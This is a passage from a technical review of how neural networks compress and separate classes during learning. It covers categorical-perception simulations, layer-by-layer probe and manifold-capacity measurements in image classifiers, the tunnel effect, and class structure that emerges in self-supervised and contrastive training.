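Adriaan Tijsseling repeated these simulations in 1997 with Harnad, one of the original researchers, and looked at individual networks as well as averages. They reported in *Warping Similarity Space in Category Learning by BackProp Nets* that the change depends on how separable the classes are after auto-association, which varied between runs with place codes. When the classes started out badly mixed, points had to move towards others in their class, and the main effect was compression. When the classes were only slightly mixed, there was both compression and separation. When the classes were already on opposite sides of the cube, the points only moved away from the boundary, producing separation without compression.

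In the last case Tijsseling and Harnad also checked the weights and found that almost none had changed except those leading to the naming unit. The network had learned which side of the cube went with which name, while its hidden layer stayed nearly as it was after auto-association.

With thermometer codes, the lines were always separable after auto-association, but only moderately, because the lines on either side of the boundary were still close neighbours. Training with labels then mainly increased the separation between categories, most strongly near the boundary. Harnad and colleagues had reported in 1991 that the networks "overshoot", warping the space more than classification requires. Tijsseling and Harnad found no overshoot with thermometer codes.

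The next experiments used two-dimensional stimuli, 16 L-shaped figures whose vertical and horizontal arms vary in length. Auto-association arranged the figures in a grid by similarity. When the classes followed the grid, training with labels mostly stretched it. In one arrangement, with a large class between two small ones, the small class nearer to the large one moved to the far end of the cube, while the other small class stayed in place and was slightly compressed. With four classes of four figures each, compression and separation were both strong.

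When the classes cut across the grid arbitrarily, only 30.8% of the networks learned them. The networks that did showed only separation, which Tijsseling and Harnad attribute to the long distances the points had to move. This conflicts with the one-dimensional results, where badly mixed classes led mainly to compression. It seems safer to conclude that the direction of the change depends on the stimuli and on how the classes divide them. The amount of movement needed depends on how badly the unlabelled arrangement fits the classes, and if the fit is bad enough, a small network fails to learn.

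### Features that follow the class

The line studies varied the fit between inputs and classes only indirectly, through the coding. Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model*, made it an explicit quantity. In their second simulation, each input is a list of N features, each −1 or 1. On k of these features, classes A and B always have opposite values. The other N − k features are random regardless of class. With N = 20 and k = 2, two features identify the class and 18 are noise.

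Thériault and colleagues first trained a denoising auto-encoder to reconstruct unlabelled inputs, using its encoding weights in reverse to decode. They then used labels to fine-tune those weights as part of a classifier with one hidden layer. Unlike the networks that learned lines, the classifier no longer had to reproduce its input, so it could discard information that did not help identify the class.

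They recorded the hidden representations of all examples after each stage and calculated the mean Euclidean distance between pairs in the same class and pairs in different classes. Their compression score is the mean within-class distance after label training minus the mean before it, averaged over the two classes, so a negative score means compression. Their separation score is the same difference for pairs from different classes, so a positive score means separation.

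The simulation used N = 10, 20, 50 and 100, each with a range of k. Each run used 1,500 examples and continued until the network classified 99% correctly. There were five runs, each with newly drawn classes and starting weights.

When k was large, labels barely changed the hidden layer. As k fell, compression and separation both grew. At the lowest values of k, compression kept growing, while separation weakened but did not disappear. An earlier simulation in the same paper used small image-like grids, but the paper describes the effect of k there in opposite ways in two places, so the second simulation is more reliable.

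Thériault and colleagues illustrate the result with the example of someone who has never seen a cat or a car and looks through hundreds of unlabelled pictures of both. Cats and cars look so different that the person then only has to learn which name goes with which. Classes that differ in one or two features out of many are harder to tell apart, and feedback has to change the network's representations more.

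### How the numbers work out

The arrangement of the inputs explains most of this. Two random examples of the same class agree on all k relevant features. They differ on each irrelevant feature half the time, and a difference adds 2² = 4 to the squared distance, so each irrelevant feature adds 2 on average. Examples from different classes also differ on every relevant feature, which adds 4k. The mean squared distance is therefore 2(N − k) within a class and 2(N + k) between classes.

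For N = 20 this gives:

| Relevant features k | Mean squared distance within a class | Mean squared distance between classes | Share of total variance on the class axis | Between-class value if only relevant features remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 50% | 40 |
| 5 | 30 | 50 | 25% | 20 |
| 2 | 36 | 44 | 10% | 8 |
| 1 | 38 | 42 | 5% | 4 |

At k = 10, pairs from different classes are three times as far apart, in squared distance, as pairs from the same class, while at k = 2 the two kinds of pair are almost equally far apart. A hidden layer that keeps most of the input's geometry has roughly these proportions before any training with labels. When k is large, such a layer already resembles the hidden layer of a classifier, so training with labels changes it little.

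The class axis in the table is the line joining the two class centres. All k relevant features change sign with the class, so each example lies at √k or −√k along this axis, and the variance along it is k when the classes are equally large. Each irrelevant feature has a variance of 1.

### Two ways to choose a direction

Thériault and colleagues use two classical methods to explain why unlabelled training sometimes suits the classes and sometimes doesn't. Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions in which the data vary most, since keeping those loses least when the data are reconstructed. It ignores labels. An auto-encoder with one hidden layer of linear units, and fewer of them than inputs, ends up with the same directions. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses the labels and looks for the direction that maximises

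S = (squared distance between the class means) / (variance within the classes),

with both quantities measured along that direction. A network that learns from classification errors does something similar in spirit.

PCA and LDA can choose perpendicular directions. In the earlier example of two long, parallel rows of dogs and cats, PCA chooses the horizontal direction, along which the rows run, and projects each dog onto the same point as a cat. LDA chooses the vertical direction, which puts all the dogs at one height and all the cats at another. A hidden layer that moved from the first projection to the second would show both compression and separation.

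If the main direction of variation separates the classes, PCA and LDA find the same direction, and labels add almost nothing. Thériault and colleagues argue that this happens when k is large, because many features varying together produce a lot of variance along the class axis.

In the binary simulation, the class axis has variance k, against 1 for any other direction, so it is the first principal component even at k = 2. PCA fails to single out the class axis only at k = 1, where the relevant feature varies exactly as much as each irrelevant one. For k = 2 and above, an auto-encoder that resembles PCA should therefore keep the class distinction in its hidden layer, and a linear probe could read it there before any label training. As k falls, the amount of irrelevant variation around the distinction grows. The labels then mainly weaken features the classifier doesn't need and strengthen the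 ones it does.

The ratio of between-class to within-class squared distance is (N + k)/(N − k), which depends only on k/N, but whether PCA finds the class axis depends only on k. For example, N = 100 with k = 5 and N = 20 with k = 1 both give a ratio of about 1.11. The class axis has five times the variance of any other direction in the first case and the same variance as the others in the second.

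Thériault and colleagues also argue from sparsity that, with a fixed number of examples, any given direction is more likely to separate the classes in a space with more dimensions. This effect is unlikely to matter at the sizes they used. By the counting formula that Gherardi uses, a hyperplane in 100 dimensions has a 50% chance of separating 202 randomly labelled points and almost no chance of separating 1,500.

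The simulation also provides little evidence about untangling, because every relevant feature separates the two classes by itself, which makes them linearly separable in the input. Any hidden layer that keeps the class axis leaves them separable. Thériault and colleagues also measured distances on the weighted sums before the non-linear step, and by the theorem of Wei and colleagues, weights and biases alone cannot change linear separability unless they merge distinct points. The simulation tracks compression and separation, and its largest changes occur in classes that a flat boundary could already divide.

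Label training changes the layer more than necessary, probably because the output weights start at random and all weights are free to change. When the class axis carries only a tenth of the variance, the output weights take longer to align with it, and in the meantime the same errors keep adjusting the hidden layer. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) covers a harder case, where the task needs features that pretraining left at nearly zero strength. It shows that when the output weights of a two-layer network adapt much faster than its hidden weights, early fine-tuning effectively updates only these "void" features.

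### The smallest values of k

The same arithmetic explains why separation weakens at the lowest k. A classifier that drops every irrelevant feature reduces the within-class distance to zero, but it also reduces the distance between classes. The between-class squared distance falls from 60 to 40 at k = 10 and from 44 to 8 at k = 2, with the remaining distances shown in the last column of the table.

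To bring it back to its old value, the network has to enlarge the relevant features by a factor of √((N + k)/2k), which is 1.2 for k = 10, 2.3 for k = 2 and 3.2 for k = 1. Separation stayed positive in the simulation, so the networks enlarged the relevant features, kept some of the irrelevant ones, or both. Thériault and colleagues describe the weakening as a side effect of dimension reduction on Euclidean distances and say that much more testing is needed to find out whether anything similar happens in people.

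They also expected the gap between within-class and between-class distance, measured before labels, to reach zero at k = 1. For N = 50 it did not, because even one relevant feature adds 4 to the between-class squared distance, as the table shows. When they reduced the magnitude of the single relevant feature to 0.6, keeping the others at 1, the gap after unlabelled training did vanish at k = 1 for N = 20. This change reduces the extra squared distance in the inputs from 4 to 1.44. It also gives the relevant feature a variance of 0.36, lower than that of any irrelevant feature, so an auto-encoder with too few hidden units would drop it first. How much labelled training must change the representation therefore depends on the strength of the relevant features as well as their number.

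Another problem is that raw Euclidean distance grows with the scale of the activations. If label training only multiplied every hidden activation by 1.5, the classes would be exactly as distinct as before. But for N = 20 and k = 2, the typical distance between classes would rise from about 6.6 to 10, which the separation score would count as a gain of 3.3. The within-class distance would rise from 6 to 9, so the compression score would show expansion. Training a classifier often increases the size of the weights, so some of the reported separation may be growth in scale. The reported compression is more convincing, because growth in scale would make it look smaller.

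Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2020), in *Categorical Perception*, avoid this by using cosine distance, which ignores the length of the activation vectors. They find the same warping in shallow and deep networks that learned to classify, so the warping does not depend on using Euclidean distance. In *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025), they derive mathematically that space expands near class boundaries when a network aims to preserve as much information about the class as possible.

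### Drawings of fish

Thériault and colleagues used abstract features and a fully connected network, which has no built-in way to recognise the same pattern in different places. Pérez-Gay, Sicotte and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates of learned categorical perception of visual stimuli with local features*, tried the same design on line drawings of fish from an experiment with people. The fish varied in the tail, upper fin, side fin and mouth, and in the position and shape of clusters of dots. The network was an auto-encoder with seven convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and seven more to reconstruct the picture. A fully connected layer then learned the class names.

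Some compression and separation appeared during the unlabelled stage. Both jumped as soon as label training began and hardly changed afterwards. The change was gradual in the group's earlier models, which learned textures with features spread over the whole image. Pérez-Gay and colleagues suggest that features with a fixed location let the network learn the classes almost at once.

Almost every unit in the last layer responded most strongly to pixels in the upper fin, the lower end of the tail, or both. None responded most to the side fin or the mouth, although those features identified the class just as well. When several features each identify the class, a network can ignore most of them, so it may reduce N features to one or two rather than to k, which complicates any prediction based on k. People who learned the same fish also reported relying on a single feature, and the size of their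 perceptual change did not depend on k.

The fish network is a weak test of the earlier result. Pérez-Gay and colleagues used only the easiest condition, with four relevant features out of six, so they could not vary k. Thériault's account predicts little change from labels in that condition, because the classes already differ in most features, yet the change was abrupt and large. This may be partly because pixel images do not weight features equally, and a cluster of dots that changes position can alter more of the image than a change in mouth shape. The researchers also deliberately overfitted the network to a small data set, which they say greatly exaggerated the effect.

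### Rules that no single feature carries

All these simulations use few classes, and in most of them similar inputs usually share a class. The binary simulation has two classes and a conjunctive rule, meaning that members of a class have the same value on every relevant feature. Changing the rule shows how much the results depend on similar inputs sharing a class. Suppose the class is instead the XOR of two features, with −1 and 1 in place of 0 and 1.

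The variance is now 1 in every direction, so PCA does not favour any of them. The class centres coincide, so LDA's ratio is zero in every direction. On the two relevant features, the mean squared distance is 4 both within and between classes. Neither unlabelled training that resembles PCA nor a linear use of the labels would find a useful direction, so comparing the two methods gives no prediction. Only a non-linear hidden layer shaped by the labels could separate these classes.

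The arbitrary groupings of L-shaped figures come closest to this among the simulations, and most of the networks failed on them. Tijsseling and Harnad suggest that backpropagation may need many more hidden units for such tasks. Thériault and colleagues expect deeper networks to untangle such classes over successive layers, but they could not test this because their own network had only one hidden layer.

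## Separability layer by layer in networks trained with labels

The cognitive scientists' simulations mostly used networks with a single hidden layer. Photograph classifiers often have dozens, so researchers can measure the depth at which classes become separable. They have mostly done this with networks trained with labels from the start. These networks have no earlier stage without labels, so researchers usually compare them with the same network at its random starting weights.

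### Probe error by depth

Alain and Bengio measured linear separability in ResNet-50, a classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. It consists mainly of 16 residual blocks, which are groups of layers. The network adds each block's output to its input, so the block modifies the representation instead of replacing it. Each channel of a block's output maps how strongly one filter responds at every position in the image. Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over all positions and fitted a linear probe to the averages after every block.

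| Blocks | Channels | Probe error on new images, block by block |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 94%, 89%, 88% |
| 4–7 | 512 | 87%, 82%, 79%, 76% |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 77%, 69%, 67%, 62%, 57%, 51% |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 41%, 39%, 31% |

Guessing would give an error of 99.9%. The error falls at every block except the eighth, where the network switches to smaller maps and more channels. About two thirds of the improvement over guessing comes after block 7.

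The late blocks have some advantage, because a probe with 2,048 inputs can fit more than a probe with 256. The difference in width can't explain the whole trend, since the error also falls from 77% to 51% across six blocks of equal width. Averaging over positions probably favours late blocks too, because early filters respond to small details whose location matters.

In Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, Alain and Bengio saw the same smooth improvement in linear separability with depth after two weeks of training. Each probe used 1,000 randomly chosen activations, which is a quarter of a layer with 4,000 activations but less than 1 in 400 of a layer with 426,320. They found no fair way to avoid this difference. They were surprised by how steady the improvement was, and later researchers described it more exactly as a near-constant improvement per layer.

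In their smallest experiment, they put probes before and after every operation in a small convolutional network for MNIST digits. With random weights, before any training, the probes' test error fell from 8% at the start of the network to 2% at the end, with the largest drop at the first relu. Random filters followed by relu spread the images over many new non-linear features, which a probe can combine. After training, the error fell at almost every step.

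Depth alone does not guarantee greater linear separability, however. Alain and Bengio also built a 128-layer fully connected network, deliberately too deep to train on MNIST, and added one connection that bypassed the first half. The network then trained successfully, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the first 64 layers, a problem that could not be detected from its accuracy.

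### Early layers that do not tighten the classes

The generalized discrimination value (GDV) falls from about 0 towards −1 as classes become tighter and further apart. It changes differently across layers than probe error does.

Schilling and colleagues trained multilayer perceptrons (networks made only of fully connected layers) with 15 hidden layers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles). The GDV passed through up to three phases. In the first few layers it stayed level, or rose as the classes became slightly more mixed. It then fell rapidly, and finally levelled off or fell more slowly.

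| Data set | Early layers with no fall | Layers of rapid fall | GDV when the rapid fall ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 5 | about −0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 5 | about −0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 5 | about −0.1 |

Schilling and colleagues suggest that complex data need preparatory transformations, which temporarily merge and recombine the classes before the network can separate them. The number of such layers grows with the difficulty of the task, but this trend rests on only three data sets, which differ in more than difficulty. The network also separates the CIFAR-10 classes only slightly, since the GDV starts at about −0.03 in the pixels and the classes still overlap heavily in layer 15.

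They then trained networks with 3, 7, 11 and 15 layers on CIFAR-10. At any given layer, the GDV was about the same in all four, although they had thought that networks of different depth might develop different representations because backpropagation starts from the output. A three-layer network would therefore end before the GDV starts to fall rapidly, and its output layer would have to separate classes hardly more compact than they are in the pixels.

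Schilling and colleagues measured the GDV in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, using photographs from Caltech-101, which has different classes. Across 175 layers, the GDV did not enter a phase of rapid decline and dropped sharply only in the second-to-last layer. They attribute the missing phase to the complexity of the photographs and the mismatch between the two sets of classes.

Alain and Bengio found steady improvement in the same architecture, but the two measurements treat position differently. Schilling and colleagues trace the late drop to the point where the network combines activations from different parts of the image. Alain and Bengio did something similar at every block by averaging each channel over positions. Two photographs of dogs can activate the same channels in different places, so their representations stay far apart until the positions are merged.

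### Fewer directions of variation

Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, asked which geometric change makes the classes easier to separate. They measured manifold capacity for 50 classes at a time in AlexNet and VGG-16, two convolutional classifiers trained on ImageNet, and also reported results for ResNet-50.

At the pixel level, the classes had almost the same capacity as random groups of images. Capacity rose with depth, mostly in the last layers, until it was about ten times the value for random groups. In AlexNet, the dimension of the class manifolds fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last, and their radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. Capacity is approximately (1 + 1/R²)/D, where R is the radius and D is the dimension, and this formula shows how much each change contributes.

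| Case | Radius R | Dimension D | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the network | 1.4 | 80 | 0.019 |
| Last layer | 0.8 | 20 | 0.128 |
| Only the dimension changes | 1.4 | 20 | 0.076 |
| Only the radius changes | 0.8 | 80 | 0.032 |

The smaller dimension alone multiplies capacity by four, and the smaller radius alone by 1.7. Cohen and colleagues made the same comparison by replacing the manifolds with balls. Balls with each layer's measured dimension but the radius from the pixels reached 90% of the full capacity in early layers and 55% in the last layers. Capacity improved only a little for balls with the measured radius but the dimension from the pixels.

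The formula leaves out the classes' positions relative to one another. If the class centres lie in similar directions from the origin, the classes cluster together and are harder to split in arbitrary ways with a hyperplane. Cohen and colleagues found that the correlation between centres decreased with depth in trained networks. When they randomised the positions of the centres, capacity rose, especially in the first layers, where the correlation was highest. Falling correlation adds to the gain in capacity, but less than falling dimension does.

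The dimension rises in intermediate layers before it falls, partly because relu usually increases the dimension while reducing the radius and the correlations. Pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, reduces the radius and dimension but usually increases the correlations. In trained networks, a sequence of convolution, relu and pooling consistently reduces the correlations and tends to reduce the radius and dimension.

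Cohen and colleagues also built manifolds from a single photograph by shifting or shearing it. For shifted images, the manifolds' dimension dropped sharply in the first convolutional layer. Differences between members of a class shrank gradually over the whole network. The early layers of a classifier can therefore do much to untangle, in DiCarlo and Cox's sense, images of one object in many positions while separating dogs from cats only slightly.

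### Stretching near the boundary

An average over whole classes doesn't show where in the space the change happens. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal borrowed a method from experiments on categorical perception, in which people judge a series of stimuli that changes gradually from one category into another. They trained an auto-encoder on MNIST, interpolated between the compressed representations of two digits, and decoded the results into a series of plausible images, for example from a 4 to a 9. They measured the cosine distance between the representations of neighbouring images at each layer of a classifier.

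Before training, the distances along the series were roughly equal, but after training they peaked where the classifier switched from 4 to 9. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal lined up many such series at their boundaries and averaged over them in a network with three hidden layers. The peak appeared in every layer and grew with depth.

The change across layers was more gradual in a convolutional network trained on 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs. A separate image generator morphed one dog into a cat, that cat into another cat, then into a second dog and back to the first. In the first convolutional layers, the distances between representations of successive images followed visible differences, and the largest came from a tongue sticking out of a mouth. In the last convolutional layers, the distances reflected both visible differences and the change of category, with a clear peak between cat and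 dog. In the last hidden layer, only steps that crossed the boundary between cat and dog produced large distances.

They also compared distances within classes with distances between classes, using a score that is higher when the two distributions overlap less. In VGG-16, the first convolutional layers scored about the same after training on ImageNet as with random weights. The score then rose with depth and was highest in the two fully connected layers at the end, so training made the clearest changes in the later half of the network.

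### Reversals during training

In *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation*, Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2024) followed the classes throughout training rather than only at the end. Their main network had one hidden layer of 20 units and learned to sort 8,192 MNIST digits into odd and even. They scaled each activation vector to length 1, then measured the radius of each class and the distance between the class centres.

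For the first 30 to 40 passes through the data, the classes shrank and moved apart. Then they slowly expanded and moved back towards each other, though never as far as their starting state. This reversal happened at nearly the same training error regardless of the optimisation method or starting weights.

At the reversal, the network still misclassified about 800 images, a tenth of the set, which Ciceri and colleagues call "stragglers". Two runs from different random weights shared about 680 of them, compared with 70 expected by chance. The stragglers lie far from the centre of their class, close to the boundaries. When the researchers retrained the network without them, the reversal disappeared, while removing the same number of random images made no appreciable difference. They suggest that once the network classifies most images correctly, further progress depends on fitting the stragglers,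 which requires making the majority somewhat less compact.

The reversal affects compression rather than linear separability. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* that in a network with one hidden layer and the best possible output weights, training accuracy rises exactly when the hidden layer becomes more linearly separable. In Ciceri and colleagues' experiment, the training error kept falling after the reversal, so the hidden layer was probably becoming more separable while its classes spread out. The expansion was also useful, since removing the stragglers from training raised the test error far more than removing random images did, although removing them helped when the test images were very noisy.

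Ciceri and colleagues suggest that the share of stragglers reflects the complexity of the data. They estimate this share at 4% for Fashion-MNIST, 11% for MNIST and 20% for a set of cursive Japanese characters. Schilling and colleagues instead rank Fashion-MNIST as harder than MNIST. The odd-even grouping may explain the difference, since it merges ten classes into two arbitrary groups. Ciceri and colleagues also measured only the first hidden layer, and report that layers near the output behave differently. In some small convolutional networks, only the distance between centres reversed.

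Separability can also fall during training. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) reports probe accuracy for EffVit, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and updates the representation of each patch using all the others. Accuracy rose in every block early in training, then declined in the early blocks while it continued to rise in the later ones. The same happened in versions with 4, 8 and 12 blocks. The paper relates this pattern to transformers having to learn to use neighbouring patches, which convolutional networks do by design.

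### Layers that add nothing

In Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50, the probes improved up to the last block. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) found that probes did not keep improving to the end when the network was large for its task. They trained multilayer perceptrons, VGG networks and ResNets on small images and looked for the first layer whose probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. On CIFAR-10 this was layer 4 in a 13-layer perceptron, layer 7 in VGG-19 and layer 20 in ResNet-34. They call the layers up to this point the extractor and the rest the tunnel.

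Probe accuracy hardly improved across VGG-19's tunnel, but the classes kept contracting and their centres moved apart. The number of directions with appreciable variance dropped to roughly the number of classes, which resembles neural collapse. The tunnel layers' weights changed little during training, yet resetting them to their starting values considerably reduced the network's accuracy.

In perceptrons of different depths, the tunnel always began at the fourth layer, so extra depth lengthened only the tunnel. This fits the common curve of Schilling and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, their GDV did not start falling until after the fifth layer, by which point Masarczyk and colleagues' probes had almost reached their final accuracy. The networks differed in size and training, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a perceptron first makes the classes about as linearly separable as it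 can and then compresses them. The two measures also lead to different advice on where to end a network. Schilling and colleagues recommend the last layer of rapid GDV decrease, while Masarczyk and colleagues found that shorter versions of VGG-19 classified about as well as the full one if they kept at least the whole extractor.

The compression makes new classes harder to separate, because a layer that keeps only the directions separating the training classes discards directions that would distinguish others. Masarczyk and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted probes for ten classes from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. In most cases, accuracy on the new classes was highest at the last layer before the tunnel and dropped after it.

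Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested how general this is using 64 networks and 8,604 probes. For each network and each of eight unfamiliar data sets, they divided the probe accuracy at the last hidden layer by the best probe accuracy at any layer. Averaged over the data sets, this ratio was below 80% for 39 networks and at least 95% for only 4.

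Networks trained on more varied data lost the least. Random crops and flips of the training images raised the average share retained from 64% to 78%. Dividing a fixed set of 10,000 training images into more classes greatly weakened the effect, while adding more images per class did little. In one 17-layer network, the tunnel started at layer 9 after training on 32-pixel images and at layer 13 after training on 224-pixel images. Most of the eight widely used ImageNet networks tested had no tunnel.

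Harun and colleagues also failed to reproduce one of the original results. Masarczyk and colleagues had trained VGG-19 on one half of the CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other. Replacing the first tunnel with the second left accuracy on the first half at about 92%, so they concluded that the tunnel was not specific to a task. When Harun and colleagues repeated this with ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet classes, the swap cut accuracy from 64% to 38% with small images and from 74% to 54% with large ones. Their revised hypothesis is that the extractor grows with the diversity of the training data until it fills the whole network.

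### Recent measurements on vision transformers

Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, tested which layers of a vision transformer transfer best. The network had 86 million weights and was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. They fitted probes for 11 other image data sets. The less a data set resembled the pretraining images, the worse the last layers did compared with the middle ones. After they fine-tuned the network on each data set with its labels, the last layers were the best again. This suggests that the late layers specialise in whatever classes they last trained on.

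They also probed inside the blocks. Each block contains a small network that expands the representation to four times its width, applies a non-linear function and then reduces it to the original width. On a set of sketches, the best probe just after the non-linear function scored 34.9%, compared with 28.5% for the best probe after the reduction and 33.0% for the best probe on whole blocks. On CIFAR-10 photographs, which are closer to the pretraining data, probing after the non-linear function gave the worst result of the three.

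Wei and colleagues proved that only a non-linear step or a loss of dimensions can change linear separability, and the sketches fit this theorem. They found a related pattern in a small vision transformer, where they could certify full linear separability at an earlier stage when they measured just after the non-linear function. But a non-linear function can also mix classes that were separate, and in their controlled tests its effect depended on how the preceding step had scaled and shifted the points.

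Probes for properties other than the class give different profiles across layers. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) describes probes on a vision transformer trained only for classification. The probes decoded object boundaries best at layers 5 and 6, and each patch's distance from the camera best at layer 8, although the class labels specify neither property. The distance information also affected later computation. When the researchers replaced activations in the middle layers, 76% of the effect remained one layer later.

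Even for class labels, the way probe accuracy changes across layers depends on how fine the classes are, so any claim that classes become separable at a certain depth refers to a particular set of labels. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports that in ResNet152, probe accuracy for the coarse division into animals and objects stopped rising around layer 124.

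### Labels, architecture and data

These networks all learned from images and labels together, and their architecture also affected the result. The main control for architecture is a network with random weights, and its results vary with the task and the measure. On MNIST, random layers reduced the probe error by three quarters. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues found very little gain in capacity in an untrained AlexNet, and Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's score stayed flat across an untrained VGG-16. When Schilling and colleagues passed artificial clusters through random weights and a logistic function, the GDV became slightly worse on average.

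The difference between the trained and untrained results includes everything the network learned about the images, so it does not isolate the effect of the labels. The network might have learned some of this, such as filters for edges and textures, without labels. Cohen and colleagues' shuffled classes do not isolate that effect either, because they shuffled the images among classes when measuring the network, after it had trained on the correct labels.

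When Ciceri and colleagues trained on random labels, the class centres still moved apart, but the radii stayed roughly constant and the reversal did not occur. Compression in their network therefore required labels that matched some structure in the images, so labels alone cannot explain it.

With the same labels, the depth at which classes separate also depends on the architecture and the data. On CIFAR-10, VGG-19 needed about a third of its layers to come close to its final accuracy, and ResNet-34 needed more than half. When Harun and colleagues enlarged the images, the start of a tunnel moved by four layers.

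To measure how much labels contribute to separability, researchers need to compare a network with one of the same architecture trained on the same images without labels. Harun and colleagues downloaded two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, one with labels and one without, and both had a weak tunnel. This is only one pair, and the two networks were probably not trained on the same input, because methods that train without labels usually alter the images more heavily. Schilling and colleagues trained a network on MNIST without labels, and its GDV improved over about 30 layers.

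## Class structure in networks that never saw labels

The network that Schilling and colleagues trained without labels was a deep belief network, the type Hinton and colleagues trained layer by layer in 2006. Each layer learns by contrastive divergence, which compares how often pairs of units are active together on real data and on the network's own reconstructions. This procedure doesn't use the digit labels.

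On MNIST, the GDV fell for about 30 layers and then slowly rose. The curve was almost the same whether the layers kept a constant width or narrowed with depth. The digits 0, 1 and 6, which have distinctive shapes, started out better separated than 4, 7 and 9, and their GDV fell faster. Schilling and colleagues suspect that beyond layer 30 the network over-generalises and merges digits it had separated. In support, they report that the late rise disappeared when they gave the network only some of the digits.

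Labels seem to speed up the separation. In the perceptrons that the same group trained with labels, the rapid fall in GDV on MNIST took only five layers, although those networks differed from the belief network in other ways. Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with learning. The researchers took artificial clusters with an average GDV of −0.115, multiplied every coordinate by 10 and applied the logistic function. This lowered the GDV by 0.031 on average, probably because it pushed most values close to 0 or 1.

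### Photographs grouped by class

Photographs are a harder test, because their classes barely cluster in the pixels. Ben-Shaul, Galanti and colleagues (2023), in *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning*, trained residual networks without labels on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 superclasses such as fish. They used VICReg, which gives the network two randomly altered views of each photograph. The loss has an invariance term, which is the squared distance between the outputs for the two views, and a regularization term, which penalises output units that vary too little across images or that correlate with one another. The regularization term is meant to keep the network from mapping every image to the same point.

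One study measured clustering with a nearest-centre classifier, which assigns each image to the class whose average activation vector is closest. When each of 500 photographs was treated as a class made up of 100 altered copies, accuracy was close to 100%. The invariance term directly trains the network to group copies this way. For the 100 real classes, whose labels the network never saw, accuracy was about 41%, compared with 1% for guessing. The grouping by photograph formed early and then levelled off, while the grouping by class kept improving until the end of training.

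Many groupings of images can be linearly separable in a wide layer, so Ben-Shaul and colleagues tested whether the real classes were easier to separate than arbitrary groupings. They trained a separate classifier on the same photographs and recorded its predictions at several stages. These predictions were an arbitrary but fixed function of the image before training and close to the true labels by the end. Linear probes on a network trained without labels predicted the later sets much better than the early ones. As that network trained, probe accuracy improved for the near-true labels but hardly at all for the arbitrary ones. Deeper layers did better on every set, and their advantage was largest for the real classes.

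As training went on, the centres of the real classes moved further apart, while the spread within each class stayed about the same compared with the arbitrary classes.

Probe accuracy for the 100 classes peaked somewhat before the final layers, as it did in the label-trained networks with a tunnel. The deepest layers helped probe accuracy relatively more for the superclasses.

The same architecture trained with labels reached a nearest-centre accuracy of 100% on its training images, but the network trained without labels scored slightly higher on new images. Much of the extra tightness that labels produced therefore applied only to images whose labels the network had seen. The altered views probably explain part of the unlabelled network's success, since adding them to the training with labels also raised the labelled network's accuracy on new images considerably.

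Ben-Shaul and colleagues attribute the grouping by class to the regularization term. The invariance term barely improved over training, while the regularization term kept falling as probe accuracy rose. This is a correlation over time in one kind of network, and they say it remains unclear how the term produces semantic classes. Removing the term would not test the attribution, because the representation would then collapse.

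### How telling images apart can group them

Class structure without labels is even more surprising in contrastive methods, such as the widely used SimCLR. To avoid giving every image the same representation, these methods push different photographs apart, and they do this to two dogs as readily as to a dog and a lorry. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) examines why the classes still end up separate.

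One explanation for this class structure is that altered views of different photographs can overlap. A close crop of one brown dog's fur may look almost the same as a crop of another's. Because the network has to place crops of the same photograph near each other, it ends up placing the two dog photographs near each other too. Chains of such overlaps can connect most of a class. This works only if the alterations are strong enough to create overlap but not so strong that dogs overlap with cats. In *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Cui, Wen and Wang (2025) prove a bound in which the error on the labelled task is limited by the error on the unlabelled task plus a trade-off term that depends on the alterations.

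Counting provides another part of the answer. Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compare the contrastive loss with a version that uses labels in one place only. In this "negatives-only" version, the network still pushes different photographs apart, but not if they share a label. With C classes of equal size, only about one in C of the other photographs shares a given photograph's label, so leaving these out changes little. They prove that the unlabelled loss exceeds the labelled one by at most

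ln(1 + e²/(C − 1)).

| Classes | Other photographs with the same label | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10% | 0.60 |
| 100 | about 1% | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | about 0.1% | 0.007 |

For comparison, the similarities in this loss lie between −1 and 1, so the loss for a single view can vary by at most 4.

If the network could place each photograph anywhere, the negatives-only loss would be lowest when every class shrank to a single point and the classes were spread evenly, as in neural collapse. This does not explain why unlabelled training groups photographs by class, because the bound on the gap between the unlabelled and negatives-only losses is the same for any labelling with classes of the same size, including a random one. No network can shrink both the real classes and the random groups to points. The preference for real classes that Ben-Shaul and colleagues measured must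 therefore come from the photographs, the alterations and the kinds of function the network learns easily.

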